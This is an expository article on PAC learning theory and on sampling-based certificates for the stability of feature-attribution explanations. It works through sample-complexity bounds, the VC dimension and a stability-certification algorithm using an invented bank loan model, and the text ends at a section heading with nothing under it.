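# PAC Learning and Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Explanations

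## What PAC learning and certified explanations are

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for studying how a computer program can learn a rule from random examples. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984. It guarantees that, with high probability over the draw of the examples, the learned rule is wrong on only a small share of new cases. Researchers have since adapted this kind of guarantee to explanations of machine-learning models' decisions. They test an explanation on random variations and, if it passes, issue a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that with high probability the explanation fails on only a small share of such variations.

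### Learning a rule from random examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. The input might be an email and the label "spam" or "not spam". The definitions below apply whether the classifier is a single line of code or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

Suppose a man has a "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet tall. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), used this rule as a target for learning. A program must produce its own rule from the weights, heights and correct labels of randomly chosen men, without being given the four limits. One simple method that works is to draw the smallest upright rectangle, on a chart of weight against height, that contains every man labeled "medium build", and to predict that label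 for anyone who falls inside.

In PAC learning, the population the men come from is called a *distribution*, an assignment of probabilities to all possible inputs. A *random sample* is a list of inputs drawn independently from the distribution. The rule the program returns is its *hypothesis*, and the set of rules it may choose from (here, all upright rectangles) is its *hypothesis class*. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same distribution.

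In the example, the fitted rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it misclassifies only men who fall in the gap between the two. The error is the probability that a man falls in that gap. A narrow gap can therefore produce a larger error than a wide one if more of the population falls in it.

Two small numbers describe how good the result has to be. The tolerance ε (epsilon) is the largest error the user will accept, and δ (delta) is the largest acceptable probability that a random sample leads the program to return a rule with an error above ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the probability is at most 1 percent that the program returns a rule that is wrong on more than 5 percent of new inputs.

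*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains why neither number can in general be zero. The "approximately" is needed because two rules may differ only on some very rare input, and a program might have to go through practically every input to tell them apart. The "probably" is needed because a sample can be unrepresentative through bad luck. If every man in the sample happens to be shorter than 5 feet 8, the fitted rectangle stops below 5 feet 8, however sensible the method.

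The guarantee holds for any distribution, and the program need not know which one, but the fresh inputs must come from the same distribution as the sample. Servedio gives the analogy of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Similarly, a rectangle that the program fitted to a sample of jockeys carries no guarantee for basketball players. The basic model also assumes that the true rule belongs to a class fixed in advance. Some such regularity is necessary, because no program could learn to predict labels decided by a separate fair coin toss for each input.

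### Where the framework came from

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, wanted a precise model of learning, like the one computability theory already had for mechanical calculation. He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. His machines learned true-or-false functions of yes/no variables. He asked for methods that provably learn whole classes of such functions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with problem size, and he wanted the classes to be useful for representing general knowledge.

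Valiant's original definition used one number, h, to set both the error tolerance and the chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the program had to return a rule that missed at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases, and the rule could never wrongly answer yes. Setting h to 100 therefore limited both to 1 percent. Valiant remarked that two independent numbers would be more precise, and definitions now use ε for the tolerance and δ for the chance of failure.

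He illustrated the idea with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of a known number of types, some common and some rare. Anyone who draws enough marbles can be more than 99 percent sure that the types they have drawn make up at least 99 percent of the urn. The guarantee allows for missing a few rare types, and for the small chance of an unlucky sample, such as one in which the same common type keeps coming up.

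Others had formalised learning before Valiant. Servedio mentions E. Mark Gold's "inductive inference" model, which grew out of computability theory, and Vladimir Vapnik's statistical theory. He finds Valiant's model novel because the number of examples and the amount of computation are both central to it, and researchers can calculate with both.

The name came later, and computer scientists usually credit it to Dana Angluin of Yale University. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), she restated Valiant's criterion with separate parameters for accuracy and confidence, and called it "probably approximately correct identification", or "pac-identification" for short.

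Valiant's rules used yes/no variables. David Haussler, then at the University of California at Santa Cruz, worked with Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Manfred Warmuth to extend the theory to regions of ordinary space, such as the rectangles above, and so to measurements like height and weight. They proved that, if computing time is ignored, a class of regions is learnable under every distribution exactly when its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a number determined by the class, is finite. The proof built on results by Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis about how fast observed frequencies approach true probabilities. To simplify part of it, they followed earlier work by Haussler and the geometer Emo Welzl on what those two called ε-nets, finite sets with at least one point in every region of probability at least ε.

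Valiant received the 2010 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. SIAM News (2013), the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, described PAC learning as the best known of the contributions cited for the award.

### Explaining one prediction

PAC learning concerns how a rule is learned and how often it is right. Explanation methods start from a finished model, good or bad, and one of its predictions. The practical demand for explanations comes from settings where someone is accountable for the prediction. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, mention doctors, who need some insight into the diagnostic steps before they can trust a model, and attorneys, who must ensure that model-assisted decisions meet judicial standards.

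One common answer is a *feature-subset explanation*, a list of some of the input's features offered as the ones that account for the prediction. Features are the separate parts of an input, such as the patches of an image, the words of a text or the answers on a form. To produce the list, an attribution method usually scores every feature, and the user keeps the highest-scoring ones. Some methods use the gradient as the score, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in the feature. Others use the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, which averages what the feature adds when it joins different groups of the other features. A quick way to check the list is to blank out every feature that isn't on it, run the model again and see whether the label stays the same.

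A *counterfactual explanation*, by contrast, is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. For a rejected loan application, it could be an application that differs in only two answers and that the model would have approved. Such an explanation gives the person affected something to aim for.

An explanation can pass the quick check and still be fragile. Jin and colleagues show a photograph that a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network for images, labels "loggerhead sea turtle". LIME, a widely used attribution method, selects a set of features from the photograph, and the network returns the same label when given only those features. Adding three more features from the same photograph changes the label to "coral reef".

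The whole photograph also gets the turtle label, so the network's output goes from turtle to reef and back to turtle as more of the unaltered image becomes visible. A reader who took the selected features to be the reason for the label would misunderstand how the network behaves, because the label also depends on which of the remaining features are present. Jin and colleagues start from the intuition that adding information to a good explanation should not change the prediction much, and by that standard this explanation is poor.

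A *robust* explanation survives changes of a stated kind, called *perturbations*. A perturbation may change the input, the explanation or the model. In the turtle case, it adds features to the explanation, up to some maximum number.

*Hard stability* means that no perturbation in the stated set changes the prediction. The turtle explanation loses it once the set allows three additions, because at least one combination of additions then changes the prediction. The *stability rate* is the share of perturbations, under a stated distribution, that leave the prediction unchanged. It can be high even when hard stability fails, and it can differ between explanations that look much the same. For another image, Jin and colleagues compared the LIME explanation with one from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The two covered largely the same features, but SHAP's was more stable with up to two additions.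 An explanation is *approximately robust* if its stability rate is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the largest share of perturbations on which it may fail.

### A loan model, and two sentences of the same form

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A bank's model takes 120 yes/no features of an applicant, such as whether she owns her home or has missed a payment in the past year, and returns "approve" or "refuse". It returns "refuse" for one applicant. An explanation lists 20 of her answers as the ones that account for this output, leaving the other 100 features unnamed.

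We can test the robustness of that list in at least two ways. One is to hold the 20 listed answers fixed and let the other 100 vary. If the output is "refuse" for every combination of the other answers, the 20 are a *sufficient reason*, which some researchers call an abductive explanation. If the output is "refuse" with probability at least p, under some stated distribution over the other answers, the 20 are a *probabilistic sufficient reason*, and p is the precision threshold. The other way, as in the turtle example, is to blank out the 100 unlisted answers, then put some of the applicant's real ones back and check whether the label stays the same.

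Checking every case is rarely possible. A hundred yes/no answers have 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and there are just as many ways to choose which of them to put back. Limiting how many can be put back helps if the limit is small. With at most three, there are 166,751 cases, which a computer can check quickly if the model is fast, but with at most ten there are about 19 trillion.

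Trying a few dozen variations and finding no failure is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often the explanation would fail on the others. A *certificate* is a statement about robustness that a procedure issues when its test is passed, either with certainty or with a stated ε and δ. A bank defending the refusal could then point to a definite claim, and a critic could check it.

A certificate that rests on random sampling has nearly the same wording as a PAC guarantee:

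- *Learning:* with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule errs on at most a share ε of inputs.
- *Explanation:* with probability at least 1 − δ, the explanation fails on at most a share ε of perturbations.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 as before, the bank's learning guarantee is about the model and the past applications used to train it. With at least 99 percent probability over the choice of those applications, the model gives the wrong label to at most 5 percent of future applicants from the same population. The explanation guarantee is about the 20 named answers on one woman's form, and it doesn't address whether refusing her was the right decision. Its sample consists of random variations on the other 100 answers. With at least 99 percent probability over the choice of that sample, at most 5 percent of such variations, under the distribution that the test used, turn her refusal into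 an approval.

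## What the PAC theorems prove

A bank that fits a rule to past applications can claim the learning guarantee only if it used enough of them for the kind of rule it was looking for. The PAC theorems give a sufficient number for many kinds of rule and prove that no number is enough for some others.

### The definition

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) call a hypothesis class H PAC learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) that meet the following condition for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution over the inputs and every target rule in H. Given at least m(ε, δ) independent examples from the distribution, labeled by the target rule, the algorithm returns a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such function is the *sample complexity* of the class.

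In the definition, the algorithm and the number of examples come before the distribution and the target, so one algorithm and one number must work for every distribution and target. If we could choose the algorithm after learning the target, every class would be learnable without any examples, because we could choose a program that returns the target. A sample size that was enough for this year's applicants but grew without limit for other populations would also fail to meet the definition.

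Valiant's original version used a single number h, with ε = δ = 1/h, and differed from this definition in what the program receives. Its basic source of data supplied only positive examples, which are inputs that the true rule classifies as yes. The program could also submit an input it chose to an "oracle" and learn whether that input was positive. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also leave out Valiant's limit on computing time, so the number of examples and the amount of computation can be treated separately.

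### Counting the rules that can mislead

Suppose the class is finite and contains |H| rules. The simplest method is to return any rule that agrees with every example in the sample. At least one exists, because the target is in the class. The method fails only if it picks a bad rule, one with error above ε, that happens to agree with all m examples. The proof bounds the probability that any such rule exists:

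1. A bad rule mislabels a random input with probability above ε, so it agrees with one example with probability below 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it agrees with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the *union bound*. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with the whole sample is at most |H|(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.
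3. Since 1 − ε is never larger than e<sup>−ε</sup>, that probability is at most |H|e<sup>−εm</sup>.
4. This is at most δ whenever m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

*Conjunctions*, for example, are rules that output yes when every condition on a list holds. Over 10 yes/no variables, a conjunction can require each variable to be yes, require it to be no, or ignore it, which makes 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 rules. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (10.99 + 4.61)/0.05, so 312 examples are enough. A single rule that is wrong 5 percent of the time has about a one in nine million chance of agreeing with all 312 random examples. Even if all 59,049 rules were that bad, the chance that any of them agreed with all 312 examples would be under 1 percent.

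The ln|H| term is needed because the bank chooses its rule after looking at the data. If the bank had fixed one rule before drawing the sample, step 1 alone would be enough. With ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or 93, a rule with error above 5 percent would make at least one mistake with 99 percent probability.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class's size, so it stays moderate even when the class is enormous. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>57</sup> conjunctions over the bank's 120 features, and 2,729 examples are enough.

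Halving the tolerance ε doubles the number of examples we need, from 312 to 624, but reducing the chance of failure δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises it only to 497. Each extra example multiplies the chance that a given bad rule still looks perfect by at most 1 − ε, so at ε = 0.05 about 46 more examples make failure ten times less likely. This is why δ appears only inside a logarithm. Valiant's original lemma has the same form. If an urn holds S types of marble, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough for his guarantee. The h outside the brackets comes from the tolerance, and the h inside the logarithm comes from the chance of failure.

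Learning a conjunction also takes little computation. A program can start with all 20 possible conditions on the 10 variables, "yes" and "no" for each, and strike out every condition that a positive example violates. If one refused applicant owns her home and another doesn't, home ownership can't be a condition for refusal. The program never strikes out a condition that belongs to the target, so its rule never outputs yes when the target outputs no. This is the simplest case of a result Valiant proved for rules that require several clauses to hold at once, where each clause joins at most k alternatives with "or" and k is fixed.

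### When no rule is perfect

The derivation so far assumes that some rule in the class makes no mistakes. But a loan office may decide two identical forms differently, and then no rule based on the forms can be perfect. *Agnostic* PAC learning drops this assumption. The distribution covers both inputs and their labels, and the learned rule's error must be at most ε above that of the best rule in the class. With ε = 0.05, if the best conjunction is wrong on 20 percent of applicants, the learned one may be wrong on up to 25 percent. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit this formulation to a 1992 paper by Haussler.

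The natural method, *empirical risk minimization*, picks a rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. If the observed error rate of every rule in the class is within ε/2 of its true error rate, the chosen rule's true error is at most ε above that of the best rule in the class. This is because the chosen rule's true error is at most ε/2 above its observed error, its observed error is no higher than the best rule's, and the best rule's observed error is at most ε/2 above its true error.

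How many examples make all the observed rates that accurate? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the chance that an observed share differs from the true one by more than t after m independent trials. The bound is 2e<sup>−2mt²</sup>. Setting t = ε/2 and adding up over all the rules gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

For the conjunctions over 10 variables, with ε and δ as before, this comes to 13,028 examples, about 42 times as many as in the perfect case.

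Most of the increase comes from the square. When some rule is perfect, the program can discard a candidate after a single mistake. Otherwise even the best rule makes mistakes, so the program has to compare error rates. Random fluctuation in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so making the comparison twice as precise takes four times as many examples.

The agnostic setting also shows what a bank gives up by choosing a larger or a smaller class. The learned rule's error is the error of the best rule in the class plus the excess that comes from having only a finite sample. Suppose the bank allows every possible function of the 10 variables instead of conjunctions only. The class then contains 2<sup>1024</sup> functions, and the best one is as accurate as any rule based on those variables can be. But under the same bound, the bank now needs 572,065 examples.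 With a smaller sample, the larger class may well do worse than the conjunctions.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The counting argument doesn't work for the "medium build" rectangles, because there are infinitely many of them. Blumer and colleagues prove this case directly. They mark off a strip inside each of the four edges of the true rectangle, with each strip holding a share ε/4 of the population. If the sample contains at least one man from every strip, the fitted rectangle reaches into all four, and the gap between it and the true rectangle has probability at most ε. A sample of m men misses a particular strip with probability at most (1 − ε/4)<sup>m</sup>. It therefore misses at least one strip with probability at most 4e<sup>−εm/4</sup>, which is at most δ when m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 480 men.

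This argument relies on the shape of rectangles. For classes in general, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the number of rules. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of marking the points yes or no, some rule in the class produces exactly those marks. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest one.

The rectangles have VC dimension 4. If four points sit at the top, bottom, left and right of a diamond, some upright rectangle encloses any subset of them and leaves out the rest. With any five points, a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point also contains any remaining point, so no rectangle can leave out that point alone.

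A finite class H has a VC dimension of at most log<sub>2</sub>|H|, because labeling d points in every possible way takes 2<sup>d</sup> different rules. The VC dimension can be lower than this bound. For example, the class of conjunctions over 10 variables has 59,049 rules, which gives a bound of nearly 16, but its VC dimension is 10. In many classes the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable numbers in a rule, such as four for a rectangle. But Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a family of rules built from the sine function that has one adjustable number and infinite VC dimension.

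A finite VC dimension helps because it limits how many ways a class can label a sample. A sample of 100 points has about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible labelings. Norbert Sauer and others independently proved a lemma that limits a class of dimension 4 to 4,087,976 of them. This limit grows only as a fixed power of the sample size. The proof can then apply the union bound to labelings instead of rules.

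The relevant labelings depend on which points are drawn, so we can't list them beforehand. We therefore imagine a second sample of the same size. Suppose some rule makes no mistakes on the first m examples and at least εm/2 on the second m. All 2m examples come from the same distribution, so every way of dividing them into two halves was equally likely, and the chance that all the mistakes fall in the second half is at most 2<sup>−εm/2</sup>. Multiplying by the number of labelings that the class can produce on 2m points, and by 2 to allow for the imagined sample, gives a bound that falls to zero as m grows. A large enough random sample is thus likely to be an ε-net, meaning that it hits every region of probability ε or more on which some rule disagrees with the target.

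Blumer and colleagues obtained this sufficient number of examples for a class of VC dimension d, with logarithms to base 2:

m ≥ the larger of (4/ε) log(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log(13/ε).

For the rectangles, the formula gives 5,135 examples, more than ten times the 480 from the direct argument. But it covers every method that returns a rectangle consistent with the sample, and it applies to any class whose VC dimension we know, subject to a mild technical condition. Their theorem also rules out learning any class of infinite VC dimension, so the number of examples needed for a learnable class never grows faster than polynomially in 1/ε.

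### What no learner can do

The negative half of that theorem is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version that applies to any learning algorithm and any sample size m below half the number of possible inputs. For each such algorithm and sample size, there are a distribution and a target rule such that, with probability at least 1/7, the algorithm returns a hypothesis with error at least 1/8.

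The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs and labels each by a fair coin toss. A sample of m examples includes at most half of these inputs. The label of each missing input is independent of the sample, so the program gets it wrong half the time, and its average error is at least 1/4. Since this is an average over all labelings, at least one labeling must give an average error of at least 1/4 over random samples. Because the error never exceeds 1, for that labeling it must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalised this theorem for computer checking.

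The bank's form has 2<sup>120</sup> possible sets of answers, about 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup>. So any program that learns with no restriction on the rule will fail on some targets, even with all the loan applications ever made. For each of those targets, another program succeeds, for instance one whose hypothesis class contains that target and few other rules. But by the theorem, no program succeeds on every target, so a bank has to assume something about the rule before it looks at the data. Choosing a hypothesis class is one way to state that assumption.

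The same coin-tossing argument applies to any class that shatters 2m points, because the class then contains every labeling of those points. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters 2m points for every m, so no sample size is enough.

For finite VC dimension, related arguments show that the upper bounds are close to the best possible. For the dependence on δ, suppose one input has probability 95 percent, another has probability 5 percent, and two candidate rules differ only on the rarer one. With fewer than 88 examples, the probability that the rarer input never appears is above 1 percent, and then the program can only guess between the rules. Blumer and colleagues used this argument to show that nearly every class needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, so the ln(1/δ) term is unavoidable, though it grows slowly as δ shrinks.

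The other lower bound grows with the VC dimension d. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that a learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples when ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100. Their proof takes a shattered set, gives one point probability 1 − 8ε, and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other, rarer points. A smaller sample is too likely to miss at least half of the rare points, and the learner has to guess the missing labels. The bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and may return rules from outside the class.

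The constants in these results are loose. For conjunctions over 120 variables, the lower bounds give 88 examples and the upper bound gives 2,729. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made no serious attempt to improve the constant. Their claim is about growth, and for conjunctions the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in the number of variables, 1/ε and ln(1/δ).

For general classes, a gap remained for decades because the upper bound multiplied d by an extra factor of about ln(1/ε), which is 3 when ε is 0.05. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed it with an algorithm that needs only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), the extra factor is unavoidable in the worst case for *proper* learners, which must return a rule from the class itself. Bagging, an older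 and widely used technique, avoids the factor by training on many random resamplings of the data and taking a majority vote among the resulting rules. The result may not belong to the class, since a vote among rectangles need not be a rectangle. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) attributes the proof that bagging is optimal to Larsen. In the agnostic setting, plain empirical risk minimization is optimal up to a constant, with on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples.

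### Few examples, much computation

All these bounds concern the number of examples, not the time a program takes to find a rule that fits them. For proper learners, Blumer and colleagues showed when a program can learn a family of classes, one for each number n of variables, in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, 1/ε and 1/δ. This is possible exactly when the VC dimension grows no faster than a fixed power of n and there is a fast algorithm, possibly a randomized one, that finds a consistent rule for any sample.

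A fast learner always yields a fast way to fit a sample perfectly, even though the learner is allowed some error. The proof treats the sample of m examples as the whole population, with every example equally likely, and runs the learner with ε = 1/(m + 1). Getting even one example wrong would mean an error of at least 1/m, which is more than ε. So whenever the learner succeeds, its rule fits every example in the sample.

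Some classes meet the first condition but very probably fail the second. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant if she meets at least one of three conjunctions, such as "missed a payment and doesn't own her home". There are at most 3<sup>360</sup> such rules over 120 variables, so 8,003 examples are enough by the counting bound. But finding such a rule that fits the sample is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

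The bank can avoid this problem by searching a larger class of rules. "(A and B) or (C and D)" is equivalent to "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)", and any "or" of three conjunctions can likewise be rewritten as a list of clauses with at most three alternatives each. Valiant's strike-out method learns rules in this form quickly. But 120 variables allow 2,275,520 such clauses, which raises the counting bound to about 31.5 million examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues use this class as their example of a wide gap between the number of examples any learner needs and the number used by the best efficient method they knew of.

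Cryptography provides evidence of a stronger limit, one that holds whatever form the learner's hypotheses take. Valiant considered the class of all functions that circuits of moderate size can compute. For each circuit size, the class is finite and the logarithm of the number of functions in it is modest, so a learner with unlimited time needs few examples. But the class includes the encryption function of any practical cipher with a fixed key. If a fast program could learn every function in the class, an attacker could run it on messages whose encryptions are known and then predict the encryptions of new messages, which a secure cipher is supposed to prevent. So if secure ciphers exist, no fast program can learn this class. Servedio notes that results of this kind need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, the conjecture behind the hardness of fitting three conjunctions.

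### Short rules

A class of infinite VC dimension can still be useful if the learner prefers simple rules. Blumer and colleagues gave the example of targets that are unions of intervals on a line. The VC dimension is infinite if the number of intervals is unlimited, but 2s if there are at most s. A program that returns the smallest number of intervals consistent with the sample never uses more intervals than the target, so it learns with a number of examples that grows with s. This does not meet the basic definition of PAC learning, in which the number of examples must not depend on the target.

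*Occam learning* generalizes the idea and is named after Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation. The counting bound shows why it works. There are at most 2<sup>b</sup> rules that take b bits to write down in a fixed language, so (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. For b = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,479 examples. A program that memorizes the labels needs about one bit per example, so the bound requires nearly 14 times as many examples as there are. To get a guarantee at this tolerance, the program has to compress the labels to roughly 7 bits per 100 examples or fewer.

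The theorem of Blumer and colleagues requires only a polynomial-time program that always returns a consistent rule whose length is at most some fixed power of the target's length, multiplied by m<sup>α</sup> for a constant α below 1. The rule needn't be the shortest, which can be too hard to find. For targets made up of several rectangles, for instance, finding the fewest rectangles that fit is NP-hard. Because m<sup>α</sup> grows more slowly than the sample size m, a large enough sample always makes the rule short by comparison. The theorem doesn't assume that the target is simple, but if the target is complicated, the program will find no short rule that fits, and the theorem gives no guarantee until the sample is much larger.

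### What the theorems assume

Every bound above assumes that the examples are independent. If a database of 312 applications contains only 31 different people, each entered about ten times, the bank has about 31 examples' worth of evidence, and the multiplication in step 1 of the counting argument is invalid. The bounds require independence only between applicants, so they still hold if the features of one applicant depend on each other in any way, for example if homeowners tend to have savings accounts.

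The future inputs must also come from the distribution that produced the sample. Anyone who uses PAC learning to answer the problem of induction, the question of how past cases can justify claims about future ones, has to grant this assumption first. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include a variant for a drifting population, in which each example comes from its own distribution while the true rule stays the same. For a finite class, the counting bound still holds, but it limits the error on the average of those distributions. A bank that collected applications over ten years would get a guarantee about the ten-year mixture, and the rule could do much worse on next month's applicants. The assumption also fails if an adversary can alter the inputs after training. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) studies how many examples a learner needs in that case.

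The theorems hold for every distribution and every target in the class, so the sample sizes must be large enough for the hardest combination of the two. On most real problems, a learner reaches a given error with fewer examples than the bounds specify, which makes the bounds poor predictors of how quickly a particular program will improve with more data.

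## How random sampling certifies one explanation

The bank can test its list of 20 answers by random sampling, without running the model on every way of adding to the list. Jin and colleagues presented a procedure for this, the Stability Certification Algorithm, at NeurIPS 2025. It uses only the labels that the model returns, so it works for any classifier. Two short theorems give the number of samples it needs, and their proofs use steps that also appear in the PAC bounds.

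### Additions and the stability rate

After the bank blanks out the refused applicant's 100 unlisted answers, an *addition* restores some of them. The model must be able to label a form with blanks. The *radius* r is the largest number of answers an addition may restore, and Δ<sub>r</sub> is the set of all additions within that limit. For r = 3, the set contains 166,751 additions, of which 161,700 restore exactly three answers.

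The explanation is hard-stable at radius r if no addition in Δ<sub>r</sub> changes the label. Its stability rate τ<sub>r</sub> is the fraction of additions in Δ<sub>r</sub> that keep the label, so hard stability means a rate of exactly 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Xue, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, reports rates for a LIME explanation of a photograph labeled "Greater Swiss Mountain Dog" of 1.00 at radii 1 and 2, 0.92 at radius 3, 0.86 at radius 4 and 0.81 at radius 8. A test for hard stability would show only that the explanation fails from radius 3 onward.

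Both definitions compare each label with the one the model returns for the list alone. If the model returned "approve" for the 20 answers alone, the list could be perfectly stable at radius 3 and still fail to explain the refusal. So the bank also has to run the model once on the list alone and check that it returns "refuse".

To pick an addition uniformly, the program first picks how many answers to put back, giving each number a probability proportional to the count of additions of that size. Then it picks that many unlisted answers at random. There are far more large additions than small ones, so at radius 3, about 97 percent of the draws put back exactly three answers.

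### Estimating the rate

The algorithm draws N additions independently, with repeats allowed, and runs the model on each. The *observed rate* is the share of draws that keep the label. The first theorem of Jin and colleagues is that if

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed rate is within ε of the true stability rate.

The draws are independent, and each keeps the label with probability τ<sub>r</sub>, however complicated the model is, so the proof can treat them as tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of draws that keep the label differs from τ<sub>r</sub> by more than ε with probability at most 2e<sup>−2Nε²</sup>. This is at most δ when N is at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which gives the formula.

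With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bank needs 1,060 samples. If 1,030 of them keep the label "refuse", the observed rate is about 97 percent, and the bank can state with 99 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 92 percent.

In this theorem, ε is the margin of error on an estimate, whereas in the definition of approximately robust it is the share of additions on which the explanation may fail. A bank that wants to certify a stability rate of at least 95 percent must therefore observe a rate of at least 95 percent plus the margin. With a margin of 0.05, the explanation must hold on every sample. With a margin of 0.02, an observed rate of 97 percent is enough, but the estimate takes 6,623 samples.

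The bank only cares whether the true rate is lower than the observed one, so it can use a one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which Seldin (2025) explains for students in *Machine Learning*. This form replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which reduces the number of samples needed from 1,060 to 922.

Jin and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.1 in their experiments, which requires 150 samples. An illustration on DebugML, a research blog that explains the method, shows an observed rate of 0.953. With ε and δ at 0.1, the true rate would be at least 0.853 with 90 percent confidence.

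### Passing without a failure

The second theorem covers the case in which every sampled addition keeps the label. If

N ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε)

and no sample changes the label, the bank may issue a certificate that the explanation is approximately robust, with the stated ε and δ. The proof is step 1 of the PAC counting argument, with additions in place of examples. If the explanation is not approximately robust, all N additions keep the label with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, which is at most δ for the N in the formula.

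For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 90 samples are enough, about a twelfth of what the estimate needs. Fewer are needed because a single failure is enough to reject the explanation, so the bank doesn't have to measure a failure rate. PAC learning needs fewer samples in the perfect case than in the agnostic case for the same reason.

The test often rejects explanations that are better than the standard requires. An explanation that keeps the label on 99 percent of additions gets through 90 samples without a failure only about 40 percent of the time. The bank can reject fewer good explanations by allowing some failures and drawing more samples. Under the exact binomial distribution, it needs 130 samples if it allows one failure and 165 if it allows two. With two failures allowed, the same explanation passes about 77 percent of the time. The bank must fix the number of allowed failures before it draws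 the samples, because the bound no longer applies if it raises the number after seeing a failure.

The no-failures theorem establishes something weaker than hard stability, although Jin and colleagues present it as a way to certify hard stability. At radius 3, a certificate with ε = 0.05 still allows up to 8,337 additions that turn the refusal into an approval. Sampling is a poor way to rule out the last few such additions. If only one of the 166,751 additions changed the label, the bank would need about 768,000 random draws for a 99 percent chance of finding it. Checking every addition once would take 166,751 runs.

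Neither sample size depends on the radius, the number of features or the complexity of the model. At radius 10 there are about 19 trillion additions, and the bank still needs 1,060 samples for the estimate or 90 for the no-failures test. This is because the proofs use only the probability that one random draw changes the label, whatever the size of the set. The number of exceptions that the certificate tolerates does grow with the radius. At radius 10 it is five percent of the additions, or about 971 billion.

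### Where the argument matches PAC learning

We can restate the test as a learning problem with only one rule to choose from. The inputs are the additions in Δ<sub>3</sub>, and the rule is "the label is always refuse". The rule's error is the share of additions that the model labels "approve", which is 1 − τ<sub>3</sub>. With one rule, the ln|H| term is zero, so the PAC bound gives the 93 samples that are enough for a rule fixed in advance. The no-failures theorem gives a slightly smaller number, 90, because its proof keeps 1 − ε instead of replacing it with e<sup>−ε</sup>.

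The estimate corresponds to the agnostic bound in the same way. For a class with one rule, that bound gives 4,239 samples, four times the 1,060 needed for the estimate, because the agnostic learner must split its margin between two error rates, while the bank can use the whole margin for the one rate it measures.

| | PAC learning | Testing one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee is about | a rule that the program chooses after seeing the sample | a list of features that the bank fixes before drawing the sample |
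| One draw | a past applicant with the correct label | a way of putting back up to r answers |
| Distribution | unknown; it comes from the population | uniform over Δ<sub>r</sub>; the tester chooses it |
| Failure | the rule gives the wrong label | the model's label changes |
| Source of the correct answer | outside records | the model's own output for the list alone |
| Samples at ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 | 312 for conjunctions over 10 variables | 90 |
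| Output | always a rule | a certificate or nothing |

The bank generates the additions with its own random numbers, so it doesn't have to assume, as a learner does, that the draws are independent and that the distribution stays the same. That doesn't show that uniform additions are the right ones to test. The bank's samples are also easier to get than a learner's, because each takes one run of the model and nobody has to find out whether an applicant repaid her loan.

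The proofs also work for other perturbations. If the bank held the 20 answers fixed and drew the other 100 at random from a stated distribution, 90 runs without a change of label would certify the list as a probabilistic sufficient reason with p = 0.95.

### Picking the explanation with the same samples

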